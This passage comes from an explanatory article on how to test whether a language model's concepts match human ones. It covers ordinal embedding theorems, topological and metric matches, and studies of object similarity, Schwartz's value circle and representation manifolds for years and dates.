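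The cases must also fill a connected region. Ellenberg and Jain describe a set of points in two clumps, one around 0 and the other around 1. Moving the second clump 1,000 units further away changes no triplet answer. They compare this to a list of words in which half are colours and half are animals. People will reliably say that red is more like blue than like a bird, but their answers don't determine whether the bird is ten times or a thousand times as far away.

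The same could happen with moral concepts. If a test includes clear cases of cruelty and of ordinary punishment but nothing in between, a perfect match on triplets won't show how far apart the two concepts are. Adding borderline cases, such as a harsh but lawful sentence, would help measure that distance.

Even without such gaps, a finite set leaves some slack, because each point can usually move a little without changing any answer. For cases on a line of length 1, Ellenberg and Jain prove a limit on the slack. Let α be the furthest that any place on the line lies from its nearest case, and suppose that the cases include both ends. If another arrangement on the line gives the same answer to every triplet question, some choice of scale, direction and starting point brings each of its points to within

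2α(log₂(1/α) + 3/2)

of the original. With about 50 evenly spread cases, α is 0.01 and the limit is 0.16, or about a sixth of the whole scale. With about 500 cases it is 0.023. These are worst cases, but Ellenberg and Jain also construct sets for which the error is nearly proportional to α, so no general limit could be much better.

Adding dimensions seems to greatly increase the number of cases needed. Arias-Castro proves a limit proportional to α for a complete ranking of distances, and one proportional to the square root of α for triplets. Halving α in *d* dimensions takes about 2^*d* times as many cases, which is 8 times as many in three dimensions and about a billion times as many in thirty.

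Simulations are more encouraging. Ellenberg and Jain placed 10 to 45 points at random in spaces of one to five dimensions, then rebuilt each set from its triplets alone. Doubling the number of points cut the largest error by a factor of roughly four to six, and the number of dimensions made no clear difference. They warn that their method may have missed the worst arrangements.

The theorems also require complete agreement, but people contradict each other and themselves. *Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding*, by Jain, Jamieson and Nowak, studies how well the method works when noise reverses some of the answers at random. But a model whose concepts differ from ours may make all its errors on the same cases, so we can't treat those errors as random noise. If a model's ranking of distances correlates with ours at 0.8, we therefore can't use these theorems to determine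 how closely the distances themselves agree.

Another difficulty is that the proofs assume human similarity judgments come from distances in an ordinary space, which may not be true. *Recovering metric from full ordinal information* (2015) addresses the same problem for metric spaces in general, and notes that the usual approach doesn't carry over directly because some of these spaces don't fit into finitely many dimensions with their distances intact.

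### How closely language models match people

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, tested both kinds of order on LLaMA3-70B, an open model trained only on text. They gave the model a few descriptions, each followed by the right word, and then a new description such as "Earth's natural satellite". They treated the activations it produced at that point as its concept of the moon. Using descriptions avoids the ambiguity of single words like "bat".

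The test of the ranking of distances used human similarity ratings of word pairs from the SimLex-999 collection, and odd-one-out choices that people made from sets of three pictures in the THINGS project. The model's odd one out was the object left after removing the two with the most similar activations. The table compares LLaMA3-70B with two older ways of representing words as points. The last column shows where each odd-one-out score falls between chance (33.3 percent) and the estimated ceiling (67.67 percent).

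| Representation | Rank correlation with similarity ratings | Odd-one-out accuracy | Share of the way from chance to ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 0.776 | 52.41% | 56% |
| DeConf sense vectors | 0.513 | 49.71% | 48% |
| FastText word embeddings | 0.464 | 43.49% | 30% |

The ceiling is below 100 percent because people disagree. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers estimated it for an earlier set of THINGS responses by collecting 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets. Most people would pick the candelabra as the odd one out from a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but they may disagree about a knife, a table and a candelabra. If 17 out of 25 people choose the table, even the best possible predictor can match only 68 percent of the answers. The ceiling for the earlier set was 67.22 percent.

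This ceiling is the score of someone who always gives the most popular answer, which is higher than one person would typically score against another. If the most popular answer gets 67.67 percent of the votes on average, two people chosen at random must agree between 51 and 68 percent of the time, depending on how the votes split across triplets. LLaMA3-70B agreed with people's individual choices 52.41 percent of the time, near the bottom of that range.

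The model did worst when people's choices depended on colour or texture, which makes sense because the people saw pictures and the model had learned only from text. Xu and colleagues note that people blind from birth also differ markedly from sighted people in what they know about colour.

The model did well at ranking cases along a single scale. Xu and colleagues used its activations to predict average human ratings on 52 scales, such as the speed or size of animals. The rank correlation was above 0.5 for 48 of the 52 scales, with a median of 0.817. The human ratings were consistent (the median correlation between two halves of the raters was 0.954), and correcting for the remaining noise raised the model's median to 0.871. The correlation was lowest for the age of clothing.

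Researchers can also ask the models the questions directly. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) did this because there is no general way to tell which activations hold a model's knowledge of meanings. They chose 128 objects from THINGS and asked each of 77 open models about 35,000 triplets, such as whether a lion is more like a banjo or a car. They used each model's answers to place the objects in a 30-dimensional space, and compared this layout with one based on 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people. To score each model, they rotated, shifted and rescaled its layout to fit the human one as closely as possible, then measured how much of the variation in the human layout it explained.

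The best predictor of a close match was instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. Larger models also tended to match better, but training on images as well as text didn't help. General ability was an imperfect predictor. GPT-5.4 scored 90.9 on BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning benchmark, yet several open models with much lower scores had layouts closer to the human one. Across the open models, the correlation between human likeness and benchmark scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.74, depending on the benchmark.

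This method relies on the idea behind the ordinal embedding theorems, that enough triplets determine a layout. But 128 objects are far from dense in 30 dimensions. Studdiford and colleagues set aside a fifth of the answers and tested how well their layouts predicted them, which is a more practical check here than relying on the theorems.

Almost all of this evidence is about everyday objects. The evidence closest to values comes from a second experiment by Studdiford and colleagues, on 213 words for emotions, in which instruction tuning again predicted a better match. A model could rank animals by speed almost as people do and still rank acts of cruelty differently.

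### What a high score can hide

Suppose a person and a model rank ten acts by cruelty and differ only in swapping the top two. Spearman's correlation for *n* cases is

1 − 6Σ*D*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *D* is the difference between a case's two ranks. Each swapped act is out by 1, so the sum is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/990, or 0.988. Longer lists can hide much worse errors. If a model moves the cruellest of 1,000 acts to the very bottom and leaves the others in order, the correlation is still 0.994. A system that searches for extreme cases is especially likely to run into an error like this.

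A model can also score well on average while matching people poorly on the concepts we care about. When Studdiford and colleagues scored each category separately, the models matched people better on furniture and containers than on animals and food. They did better on typical members of a category than on unusual ones and worse on words with several meanings. Muttenthaler and colleagues found a different pattern in image models, which captured the features people use to compare animals and food but did poorly with royal and sports-related objects.

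The choice of cases can also raise a score. Ten colours and ten animals have 190 distances between them, 90 within the groups and 100 between them. Suppose people and a model both rank every distance within a group as shorter than every distance between groups, but their rankings are otherwise unrelated. The expected rank correlation is still about 0.75, even though the model matches people only in separating colours from animals.

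A model could get the same score without learning even that. If the cases were photographs, with every animal on grass and every colour sample on a table, the model could respond only to the background. A rank correlation of distances is also poor evidence of a topological match, because the nearest neighbours within each group are random in this example. Calculating the correlation separately for each group would reveal the problem, since both correlations would be close to zero.

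The result also depends on the measure. In the earlier example of four acts, doubling one unit's readings lowers the ordinary correlation from 0.94 to 0.21, but the rank correlation only from 0.96 to 0.48. Linear predictivity, which measures how well the best linear map predicts one set of activations from another, wouldn't change at all.

Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, show that such choices affect real comparisons. They grouped 35 image models trained on the same pictures into families by design and training, then checked whether each of several measures rated models in the same family as more alike than models in different families. RSA separated the families best, with the average similarity within families exceeding the average between families by 3.95 times the typical spread. A related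 measure, centred kernel alignment, reached 3.91, while linear predictivity separated the families less well. The same general pattern held when they tested whether each measure could tell regions of the visual cortex apart in brain scans.

This counts in favour of RSA for detecting differences between systems. But a measure that can distinguish models by how engineers built them won't necessarily show whether a model shares our concepts. The measures sometimes agree, however. Studdiford and colleagues found that RSA, centred kernel alignment and their own fitting method gave highly correlated scores. All three depend on the arrangement of the cases, so their agreement is less reassuring than agreement with a very different kind of measure would be.

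A high score on any of these measures also doesn't determine what a system will do. Klabunde and colleagues point out that networks with apparently similar representations can produce different outputs. In the example of Ann and Carol, all the distances match, so any measure based on distances gives a perfect score, but a system that used Carol's scale to avoid cruelty would prefer a whipping to a jeer.

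## Matching topology

A topological match keeps neighbours together but ignores distances. This is a strict test for concepts that people arrange in a loop or with a fork, but almost any arrangement passes if the concept is a plain scale or a solid region.

### What a homeomorphism keeps

Mathematicians call such a match a homeomorphism. Let *X* be the space of a human concept and *Y* the space of a model concept, and let *f* send each case in *X* to its counterpart in *Y*. Then *f* is a homeomorphism if every point of *Y* is the counterpart of exactly one case in *X*, and if both *f* and its inverse, which leads back from *Y* to *X*, are continuous. Continuity means that for every case *x* and every ε > 0, however small, there is some δ > 0 such that

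*d*(*x*, *x*′) < δ implies *d*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*x*′)) < ε

The first *d* is the distance in *X* and the second is that in *Y*. The condition means that you can keep the change in a case's counterpart as small as you like by keeping the change in the case small enough.

The clock shows why the inverse needs to be continuous too. People think of the time of day as a circle, but a program may store it as a number from 0 up to, but not including, 24. The map from the stored number to the clock face is one-to-one and continuous, but its inverse isn't continuous. The times 23:59 and 00:01 are neighbours on the clock face but lie at opposite ends of the program's scale. A program that used the stored numbers to find appointments close together would miss a pair on either side of midnight.

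A homeomorphism can't join separate pieces, split a piece, open a loop, fill a hole or remove a fork. Suppose someone's concept of cruelty starts with mild unkindness and then forks into physical and emotional cruelty. Removing the case at the fork leaves three separate branches, whereas removing a point from a line leaves at most two pieces. So no homeomorphism maps this concept onto that of a model that puts all cruelty on one line. But a homeomorphism doesn't have to preserve size, distance or direction, so a model whose concept does match the person's could still treat a slap and a whipping as almost identical when the person sees them as very different.

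### Reversals and solid regions

A one-to-one map from one unbroken scale onto another is a homeomorphism if it preserves the order of cases. The map can't jump, because a jump would skip part of the second scale, and its inverse can't jump for the same reason. Any homeomorphism between two such scales must either rise throughout or fall throughout, since a map that rose and then fell would send two cases to the same point.

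A topological match may therefore turn the scale upside down, as Carol did with Ann's. On one scale, it requires less than an order match, and it doesn't establish which end is good and which is bad. At least on a single scale, we can find the direction of the whole scale by learning which of two acts the model treats as worse.

A match may be even less informative in more dimensions. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, and open if it doesn't include its boundary. Any open convex region can be stretched to fill the whole space by pushing its points outwards from one in the middle, so all such regions with the same number of dimensions are topologically alike. If cruelty and fruit both occupied open convex regions of a three-dimensional space, they would match perfectly. Stretching doesn't change the number of dimensions, though, so the test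 can reveal that a model has merged two distinctions into one.

Specifying which of the model's points corresponds to each human case doesn't help much. In a space of two or more dimensions, a homeomorphism can map any finite list of distinct points to any other list of distinct points of the same length. For example, it could map the human point for a slap to the model's point for a whipping, and the human point for a whipping to the model's point for a slap.

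### Neighbour graphs and persistent homology

Matching topology is even less restrictive for a finite set of cases taken on its own. If δ is smaller than the distance from a case to its nearest neighbour, no other case lies within δ, so any mapping is continuous there. All 24 ways of pairing four acts with four points in a model are therefore homeomorphisms.

Researchers get around this by choosing a scale. They join every pair of cases closer than some threshold and compare the resulting neighbour graphs. In the earlier example of four acts, the two shortest distances for both people and the model join the whipping with the unfed dog, and the forgotten child with the child sent to its room. Using the four shortest distances, both graphs are a ring that runs from the whipping to the unfed dog, the forgotten child, the child sent to its room and back to the whipping.

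Doubling the readings of the model's second unit leaves the ring intact but changes the finer graph completely, because the two closest pairs are now the whipping and the child sent to its room, and the unfed dog and the forgotten child. Stretching an axis is a homeomorphism of the plane, so it would not affect a purely topological measure, but it leaves a neighbour graph unchanged only at some scales.

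Persistent homology uses every scale instead of choosing one. It raises the threshold from zero and records when separate pieces merge and when loops appear. It fills in a triangle once all three sides are present, and a loop disappears once filled triangles cover it. Features that last over a wide range of thresholds are more likely to be real.

In the original example, the model's four points merge into two pieces at distance 3 and form a loop at 4, which the diagonals fill at 5. For the people, the loop lasts from 7 to 8. Both loops are short-lived, and four cases are far too few to show that a concept has a hole.

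Larger samples can reveal more. Lin and Kriegeskorte describe recordings of brain cells in which the patterns of activity in the primary visual cortex lay on something like a sphere. The patterns of grid cells, which help animals navigate, lay on a doughnut-shaped surface.

### Topological RSA

Lin and Kriegeskorte also propose topological RSA, which ranges between comparing distances and comparing neighbour graphs. It replaces each distance *d* with a number between 0 and 1, using a lower threshold *l* and an upper threshold *u*:

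- 0 if *d* ≤ *l*
- (*d* − *l*) / (*u* − *l*) if *l* < *d* < *u*
- 1 if *d* ≥ *u*

If *l* is 3 and *u* is 7, the people's ratings of 2, 6, 9, 8, 7 and 4 become 0, 0.75, 1, 1, 1 and 0.25. Setting *l* to zero and *u* to the largest distance gives ordinary RSA. Bringing the two thresholds together gives something close to a neighbour graph.

Small distances are flattened because the differences between them may be mostly measurement noise. Large distances may vary for reasons that have little to do with what the system computes. Once a brain region can tell two pictures apart perfectly, moving their representations further apart doesn't help it. Lin and Kriegeskorte compare this to a storage room, where related things need to be together but unrelated things can go in many different places.

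One demonstration of the method used 40 points from each of four curves. Two were figure-eights that crossed themselves in the middle, giving each two holes. In the other two, the strands passed close to each other without touching, leaving one hole. One curve of each kind was flat and the other was bent. Comparing straight-line distances grouped the flat curves together and the bent ones together. Comparing the shortest routes through a neighbour graph grouped the curves by number of holes instead, because the crossing creates a shortcut between many pairs of points.

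They then tested it on brain scans of 24 people looking at 62 pictures of faces, objects and places. The task was to identify which of eight visual regions a set of distances came from, by comparing it with the average for each region in the other 23 people. Summaries that emphasised topology and those that emphasised geometry didn't differ significantly in accuracy (*p* = 0.434). Summaries that registered only the very closest neighbours did worse than either.

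A similar test was to identify the layer in ten copies of an image classifier, each trained from different random starting weights. The two kinds of summary again did about equally well with little noise, but the geometric summaries did better when Lin and Kriegeskorte added more noise to the distances (a standard deviation of 0.2 or above). This result counts against one of the motives for the method, which was that neighbour relations might withstand noise better than distances do.

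These tests don't show that exact distances are unnecessary, because Lin and Kriegeskorte converted the distances to ranks before applying the thresholds. Even their geometric summaries contained only the order of the distances. Topology can also miss a real difference in what a system does. Lin and Kriegeskorte give the example of a brain that represents the angles of edges in a circle but distinguishes angles near the vertical and horizontal more finely than others. Its representation has the same topology as that of a brain that distinguishes all angles equally well.

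### Hues, weekdays and years

A topological match is most informative for concepts with an unusual shape. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) defines a concept as a topological space with a real-world meaning. A model represents the concept by mapping each value to a different activation. If this map is continuous and the concept's space meets a mild condition, the activations have the same topology as the concept. An interval becomes a curve, a circle becomes a loop and a rectangle becomes a sheet, although each may bend through many dimensions.

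For example, the condition can be that the space is compact. An interval of numbers is compact if it has finite length and includes both ends. The program's scale for the time of day leaves out 24, so it is not compact and can wrap continuously onto the clock face without matching its topology.

Modell tested a method for finding such shapes in the activations of Llama 2-7b, an open language model. The activations were for songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, and the release years lay along a curve. Moving the activations along that curve changed the release year the model gave when it completed a prompt about a work, so the model was using the curve.

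People perceive hue as a circle, running from red through yellow, green, blue and purple back to red. The wavelengths of visible light form a line with red and violet at opposite ends. A system that classified colours only by wavelength would therefore put red and violet as far apart as possible, even though they look similar to people.

The topology of the full range of colours is less clear-cut. Modell mentions that it can be described as a circle combined with a plane or as a cube. Only the first has a loop that can't shrink to a point. If every hue fades into the same grey, the hole in the middle of the loop closes, so a test that uses only vivid colours could find a loop that a test with greys would not.

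An AI's representations of the weekdays can form a loop with the days in the wrong order. Seven days can be arranged in 360 different rings, not counting rotations and reflections, and only one of them puts every day next to the day before and the day after. Persistent homology would find a loop in all 360 because it ignores which day is which, but comparing labelled neighbour graphs would identify the right one.

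### Schwartz's circle of values

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed that ten basic human values form a circle, running from self-direction through stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism back to self-direction. Neighbouring values have compatible motives, and opposite values conflict. Someone who cares a lot about independence will probably also value novelty, but is less likely to value conformity. The circle shows how these concepts relate to one another, not how people grade acts within a concept such as benevolence.

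Researchers usually test the theory with a questionnaire of 57 short descriptions of people. Participants rate how much each person is like them, and multidimensional scaling places values close together if the same people tend to rate both highly. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the theory of basic individual values*, divided the ten values into 19 and found that such analyses largely supported the predicted order. Ten values can be arranged in a ring in 181,440 different ways, so predicting the order correctly is much stronger evidence for the theory than finding a ring.

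The wording of the questionnaire contains much of the circle. Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, used language models to turn each description into a list of numbers, without using anyone's answers. For the best of five models, the similarities between the 19 values correlated at 0.74 with those in human data from 49 countries. Scaling produced a ring. After it was rotated to fit the human ring, its two coordinates had congruence scores of 0.88 and 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match.

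At first, hardly any values came out as opposites, because all the descriptions used similar language. Pellert and colleagues solved this by subtracting the average of all 57 lists from each one. This subtraction always creates some opposition. With only two descriptions, for example, it would make them exact opposites, however similar they were. The evidence is therefore that the right pairs became opposites. The models may also have seen the questionnaire in training, since it is freely available online, although Pellert and colleagues doubt that this matters much.

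When models answer the questionnaire themselves, the result depends on the prompt. In *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (2024), Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues gave it to six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, 300 times for each kind of prompt. They scored each model's arrangement of values by its squared distance from the human one, with 0 a perfect fit. With the plain instructions, the scores ranged from 0.42 to 0.92. When the prompt told the model to answer as someone who held a particular value, such as obeying all laws, the scores fell to between 0.10 and 0.23.

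In these role-played answers, the models rated values near the assigned one highly and values on the far side of the circle low, although the prompt didn't mention these other values. The models had evidently learned which values go together in people. But this is knowledge about human characters, and the models' answers fit the circle poorly when they were given plain instructions, which is evidence against treating the circle as the structure of their own values.

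Differences between models also follow the circle to some extent. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a set of values for language models, one of which is risk-taking, and correlates them with Schwartz's. The correlations with risk-taking, going round the circle from self-direction to universalism, are 0.60, 0.58, 0.49, 0.24, 0.16, −0.78, −0.72, −0.57, 0.09 and 0.18. They are highest around self-direction and stimulation and lowest around security and conformity, as Schwartz's theory would suggest, although the drop between power and security is abrupt.

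Agreement is much weaker for individual statements. Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, had 35 people and 12 models rank 140 moral statements by priority. They placed the statements in one space for the people and one for each model, then compared the distances between statements in the human space with those in each model's space. The rank correlations ranged from −0.04 to 0.18.

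The method may explain part of this poor result. The human space reflects differences between people's viewpoints, while each model's space reflects differences between ten runs of the same model, which may be mostly random. Two models gave the same ranking every time, so Zheng and colleagues couldn't calculate a space for them. But agreement was also weak in a simpler comparison, where they correlated each model's average ranking with the most similar of three typical human viewpoints. The median correlation was only 0.14.

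### The circle inside the models

In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2025) looked for the circle in the activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They found a direction for each of the ten values by comparing responses that expressed the value with responses that didn't. They did this with and without a prompt telling the model to prioritise the value, and kept what the two results had in common. Two dimensions accounted for 72.5 percent of the variation among the ten shared directions.

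Han and colleagues fitted these directions to Schwartz's circle. The fit was good for his four broad groups of values (an *R*² of about 0.6 to 0.7) and better than chance for the ten separate values. The result for the groups is weaker evidence than it seems, because four groups can be arranged in a ring in only three different ways.

Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, ran a larger test with 20 values and about 26,000 examples. They found a direction for each value by several methods and measured the cosines between these directions. They then correlated the ranking of the cosines with the ranking the theory predicts if the values are spaced 18 degrees apart around a circle. The table gives some results for Qwen3.5-9B as a base model and after instruction tuning.

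| How the directions were found | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Optimising the model's answers | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Subtracting average activations | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Subtracting averages of separated features | 0.51 | 0.33 |

Larger models in the same family matched the circle better, but general ability predicted the match poorly. Gemma-4-31B scored 0.38, below the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B at 0.41. Instruction tuning weakened the match, whereas Studdiford and colleagues found that instruction tuning was the best predictor of human-like judgments about objects. The two findings are compatible because the match to the circle was measured in the models' activations, while Studdiford and colleagues studied their answers.

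Abootorabi and colleagues report a *p*-value below 10⁻¹³ for their best result. This calculation treats the 190 pairs of values as independent, although each value appears in 19 of them. A fairer test would shuffle the values around the circle many times and check how often a shuffled order fits as well. Even the best correlation, 0.51, leaves most of the variation in the ranking unexplained.

Like Carol's scale, the cosines also can't be used to detect a reversal. If all 20 directions pointed the opposite way, so that moving along the benevolence direction made the model less benevolent, every cosine between them would be unchanged.

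Testing the model's behaviour can establish which way the directions point. Abootorabi and colleagues pushed the model along one direction at a time and measured how often it chose answers expressing each of the other values. The directions that best matched the circle tended to strengthen neighbouring values and weaken opposite ones. Directions found by optimising the model's answers changed the intended value about as well, but their effects on the other values were much less predictable. A developer using one of these to make a model more benevolent would have little idea how it would change the weight the model gives to power.

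## Matching distances

A metric match is the strictest of the three grades, and several looser conditions lie between it and a topological match.

### Isometry

As before, let *f* send each human case to its counterpart in the model. Then *f* is an isometry if, for every two cases *x* and *x*′,

*d*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*x*′)) = *d*(*x*, *x*′)

It is an isometry up to scale if one positive number λ satisfies

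*d*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*x*′)) = λ · *d*(*x*, *x*′)

for every pair. Ratings from 0 to 10 and distances between activations have no unit in common, so only the second condition makes sense for people and models.

The earlier example of four acts fails this test. Dividing each of the model's six distances by the corresponding human rating gives 1.5, 0.67, 0.56, 0.63, 0.57 and 0.75. In a metric match, all six ratios would be equal, but the largest is 2.7 times the smallest, even though the two sets of distances correlate at 0.94.

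Even a perfect correlation between two sets of distances doesn't establish a metric match, because adding a constant to every distance leaves the correlation unchanged. Three evenly spaced cases on a line have distances of 1, 1 and 2. Adding 1 to each gives 2, 2 and 3, which correlate perfectly with the originals but are the side lengths of a triangle, so the cases no longer lie on a line. A test for a metric match should also check that a distance of zero in one space corresponds to a distance of zero in the other.

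On a single scale, an isometry up to scale turns each score *s* into *as* + *b*. If *a* is negative, the scale is upside down, like Carol's. If *a* is positive, the two scales differ only as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. Statisticians call these interval scales, and the utilities of decision theory are another example. Once two pairs of scores are matched, all the others are determined. If Ann gives a jeer 1 and a whipping 9, and a model gives them 10 and 50, then her 4 for a slap must correspond to the model's 25. If the two shared only a ranking, the model's score for the slap could be anywhere between 10 and 50.

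In *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021) measure how far two representations are from being isometric. They fit one set of points to the other, much as Studdiford and colleagues did but without rescaling, and measure the remaining gap, which statisticians call the Procrustes distance. Another version first scales both sets to the same overall size. Unlike RSA scores, these measures obey the triangle inequality, so two models that are both close to a third can't be far from each other.

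### Between topology and metric

One way to relax the metric grade is to let distances stretch by different amounts, within a limit. Suppose that for some positive number *a* and some *K* of at least 1,

*a* · *d*(*x*, *x*′) ≤ *d*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*x*′)) ≤ *Ka* · *d*(*x*, *x*′)

When *K* is 1, bounded stretching is an isometry up to scale. For the four acts, *K* is 2.7. If people consider one distance more than *K* times as long as another, it must also be longer in the model. If the ratio is smaller, the model may order the two distances differently.

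Another condition is that the model preserves betweenness. A case *y* lies between *x* and *z* if going through it adds nothing to the distance, so that *d*(*x*, *y*) + *d*(*y*, *z*) = *d*(*x*, *z*). With ordinary straight-line distances, *y* is then on the line segment from *x* to *z*. In a flat space of two or more dimensions, a map that preserves betweenness can stretch an axis but can't bend a straight line.

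Betweenness is central to the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces. The dimensions of a conceptual space are qualities such as hue or weight, and a concept is a region in the space. Strößner's *Criteria of naturalness in conceptual spaces* quotes Gärdenfors's 1990 thesis that a property is "natural only if the region is convex". A convex region contains everything between any two of its points, so if a slap and a whipping are both cruel, anything between them should be cruel too. A topological match doesn't guarantee convexity, because a homeomorphism can bend a convex region into a crescent. In a model with a crescent-shaped concept of cruelty, the average of the activations for two cruel acts might not represent a cruel act at all.

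Whether one thing lies between two others depends on how we measure distance. Suppose acts differ in pain and humiliation, and one act scores 0 on both while another scores 4 on both. An act that scores 4 for pain and 0 for humiliation isn't between them in ordinary (Euclidean) distance, because it isn't on the line segment joining them. But it is between them if we add up the differences on each dimension (the "city-block" metric), because it is 4 away from each and they are 8 apart. Gärdenfors holds that one of these two metrics suits many applications, but that colour words need polar coordinates, in which hue is an angle.

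The thesis also has critics. If people sort cases by their nearest prototype, the resulting regions are always convex with straight-line distances, but not with every other metric. In *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, Hernández-Conde argues against requiring convexity. Mormann argues that convexity often fails to separate natural colour predicates from predicates such as "grue", which philosophers define as green until some date and blue afterwards. He thinks topological properties such as connectedness separate them better while assuming less. *Reasoning about Categories in Conceptual Spaces* considers star-shaped regions, in which a straight path within the region links some central case to every other member. Being star-shaped is a stronger condition than connectedness but a weaker one than convexity.

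Convexity might also help people with different spaces to communicate. Warglien and Gärdenfors use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which implies that if a continuous map sends a closed, bounded, convex region into itself, at least one point stays where it is. If the map describes how a meaning changes as it passes between two people, a fixed point is a meaning they share, or a "meeting of minds". But this guarantees very little agreement. Carol's scale turns each of Ann's scores *s* into 10 − *s*, so they would agree only about an act that scored exactly 5.

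### When path lengths agree

In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) work out when a model preserves the distances within a concept. They define a feature as a metric space whose points are the feature's possible values. A feature that is simply present or absent has one value. A hierarchy has separate values, with distances measured along the branches of a tree. Years form an interval, and hues form a circle, with distances measured the shorter way around.

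Their continuous correspondence hypothesis is that the model represents each value *z* by a direction φ(*z*), a vector of activations scaled to unit length, and that φ is continuous and one-to-one. The points φ(*z*) form a curve or surface called a representation manifold. If the feature is compact, these properties of φ are enough for the manifold to match it topologically, as in Modell's later paper.

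A further hypothesis brings in distance. For values that are close enough together, the cosine between their directions depends only on how far apart they are:

cos(φ(*z*), φ(*z*′)) = *g*(*d*(*z*, *z*′)²)

Here *g* is a smooth function that decreases at zero, so the cosine falls as the distance grows. Nothing else about *g* matters.

The squared straight-line distance between two directions of length one is 2 minus twice their cosine. For a very small distance *d*, the cosine is approximately 1 + *g*′(0)*d*², where *g*′(0) is the slope of *g* at zero and is negative. The squared distance between the two directions is therefore about −2*g*′(0)*d*², and the distance itself is about √(−2*g*′(0)) times *d*. Any path consists of many such small steps, and each is multiplied by the same constant. So if η is a path through the feature's values, γ is the corresponding path in the model and *L* is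 length,

*L*(γ) = √(−2*g*′(0)) · *L*(η)

The shortest routes along the surface therefore match the shortest routes between the feature's values, up to the choice of a unit.

The theorem is about distances along the surface, which can differ from straight-line distances through the surrounding space. On a circle, a half turn is twice as long as a quarter turn, but the straight line between its ends is only 1.41 times as long as the one for the quarter turn. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) likewise notes that cosine distance follows distance in meaning among neighbouring concepts but diverges from it for concepts far apart. An RSA score based on cosines could therefore understate a real match.

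The result depends mostly on the hypothesis about cosines, which requires *g* to be the same everywhere along the surface. We can easily satisfy this hypothesis if we choose the feature's distances afterwards. Any smooth curve perfectly matches the distances in an interval if we define those distances as lengths along the curve. The claim is informative only if the distances come from an independent source, such as the calendar or people's judgments.

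### Years, dates and colours

Modell and colleagues tested the theory on the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. They took activations from its seventh layer and used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates overlapping features, to isolate the part that represented the year. To measure distances along the resulting curve, they linked each year to its ten nearest neighbours and added up the lengths of the links on the shortest route between two years.

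The years fell along the curve in almost perfect order. Spearman's correlation between the years and their positions was above 0.99. Kendall's correlation, which is based on the order of each pair, was 0.97, so about 98.5 percent of pairs were in the right order. But the distances between years didn't match the calendar, because recent years were further apart than earlier ones.

They then replaced each year with log(2019 − year), which counts back from the model's release on a logarithmic scale. On this scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 covers log(30/20) and the decade from 1900 to 1910 covers log(119/109), so the later decade is 4.6 times as long. The halfway point between 1900 and 1999 falls in 1970. Distances between years on this scale had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the curve.

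A correlation alone might have hidden the mismatch between the curve and the calendar. If the curve followed the logarithmic formula exactly, its distances would still correlate with calendar distances at about 0.93. The mismatch was clearest in a plot, where the points didn't fall along a straight line. The logarithmic and calendar scales are also topologically identical, so no test of order or neighbours could have distinguished them.

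Modell and colleagues chose the logarithmic scale only after calendar time had failed to fit, so its success is less convincing than if they had predicted it. Still, they had little freedom to adjust the formula, because they took its only adjustable number from the model's release date.

The calendar may be the wrong standard for a model's concept of years, because the human concept consists of how people judge them. In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) had 12 models rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524. For most models, the best predictor of the ratings was a logarithmic distance from 2025. They compare this to the Weber–Fechner law in psychology, by which equal differences seem smaller between larger quantities. They also found an uneven spacing of years in models that only turn text into lists of numbers, and suggest that it comes from the training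 text. But they didn't collect the same ratings from people, so they could compare the models only with a general law of perception, not with measured human judgments about years.

Modell and colleagues studied embeddings of dates and colours from OpenAI's text-embedding-large-3. The 365 dates formed a loop, with 31 December next to 1 January, and distances along it correlated at 0.97 with distances around the calendar. Hues also formed a loop, in the order of the standard colour wheel, but the evidence that distances matched too was weak.

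Modell and colleagues found these matches only after reducing the model's 3,072 dimensions to a few. They doubt that the discarded dimensions were mostly noise, because they often showed clear structure. They suggest that similarity in the model is richer than any simple circle or line. If so, part of the model's representation of dates matches the human idea of a calendar, but the model may rely on other distances when it uses dates.

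A neat shape may also come from a different concept than the one being studied. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, looked for shapes in three language models doing two-digit arithmetic. In 23 × 17 = 391, for example, a shape that seems to represent the final digit might really represent 3 × 7 = 21, which determines that digit. The researchers removed such related concepts from the activations and checked whether the evidence for the shape became stronger. It did in only 19 percent of 1,330 tests, and they classed the other shapes as inherited from related concepts. Similarly, a shape that seems to represent degrees of cruelty might really represent degrees of pain.

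### Steering along the surface

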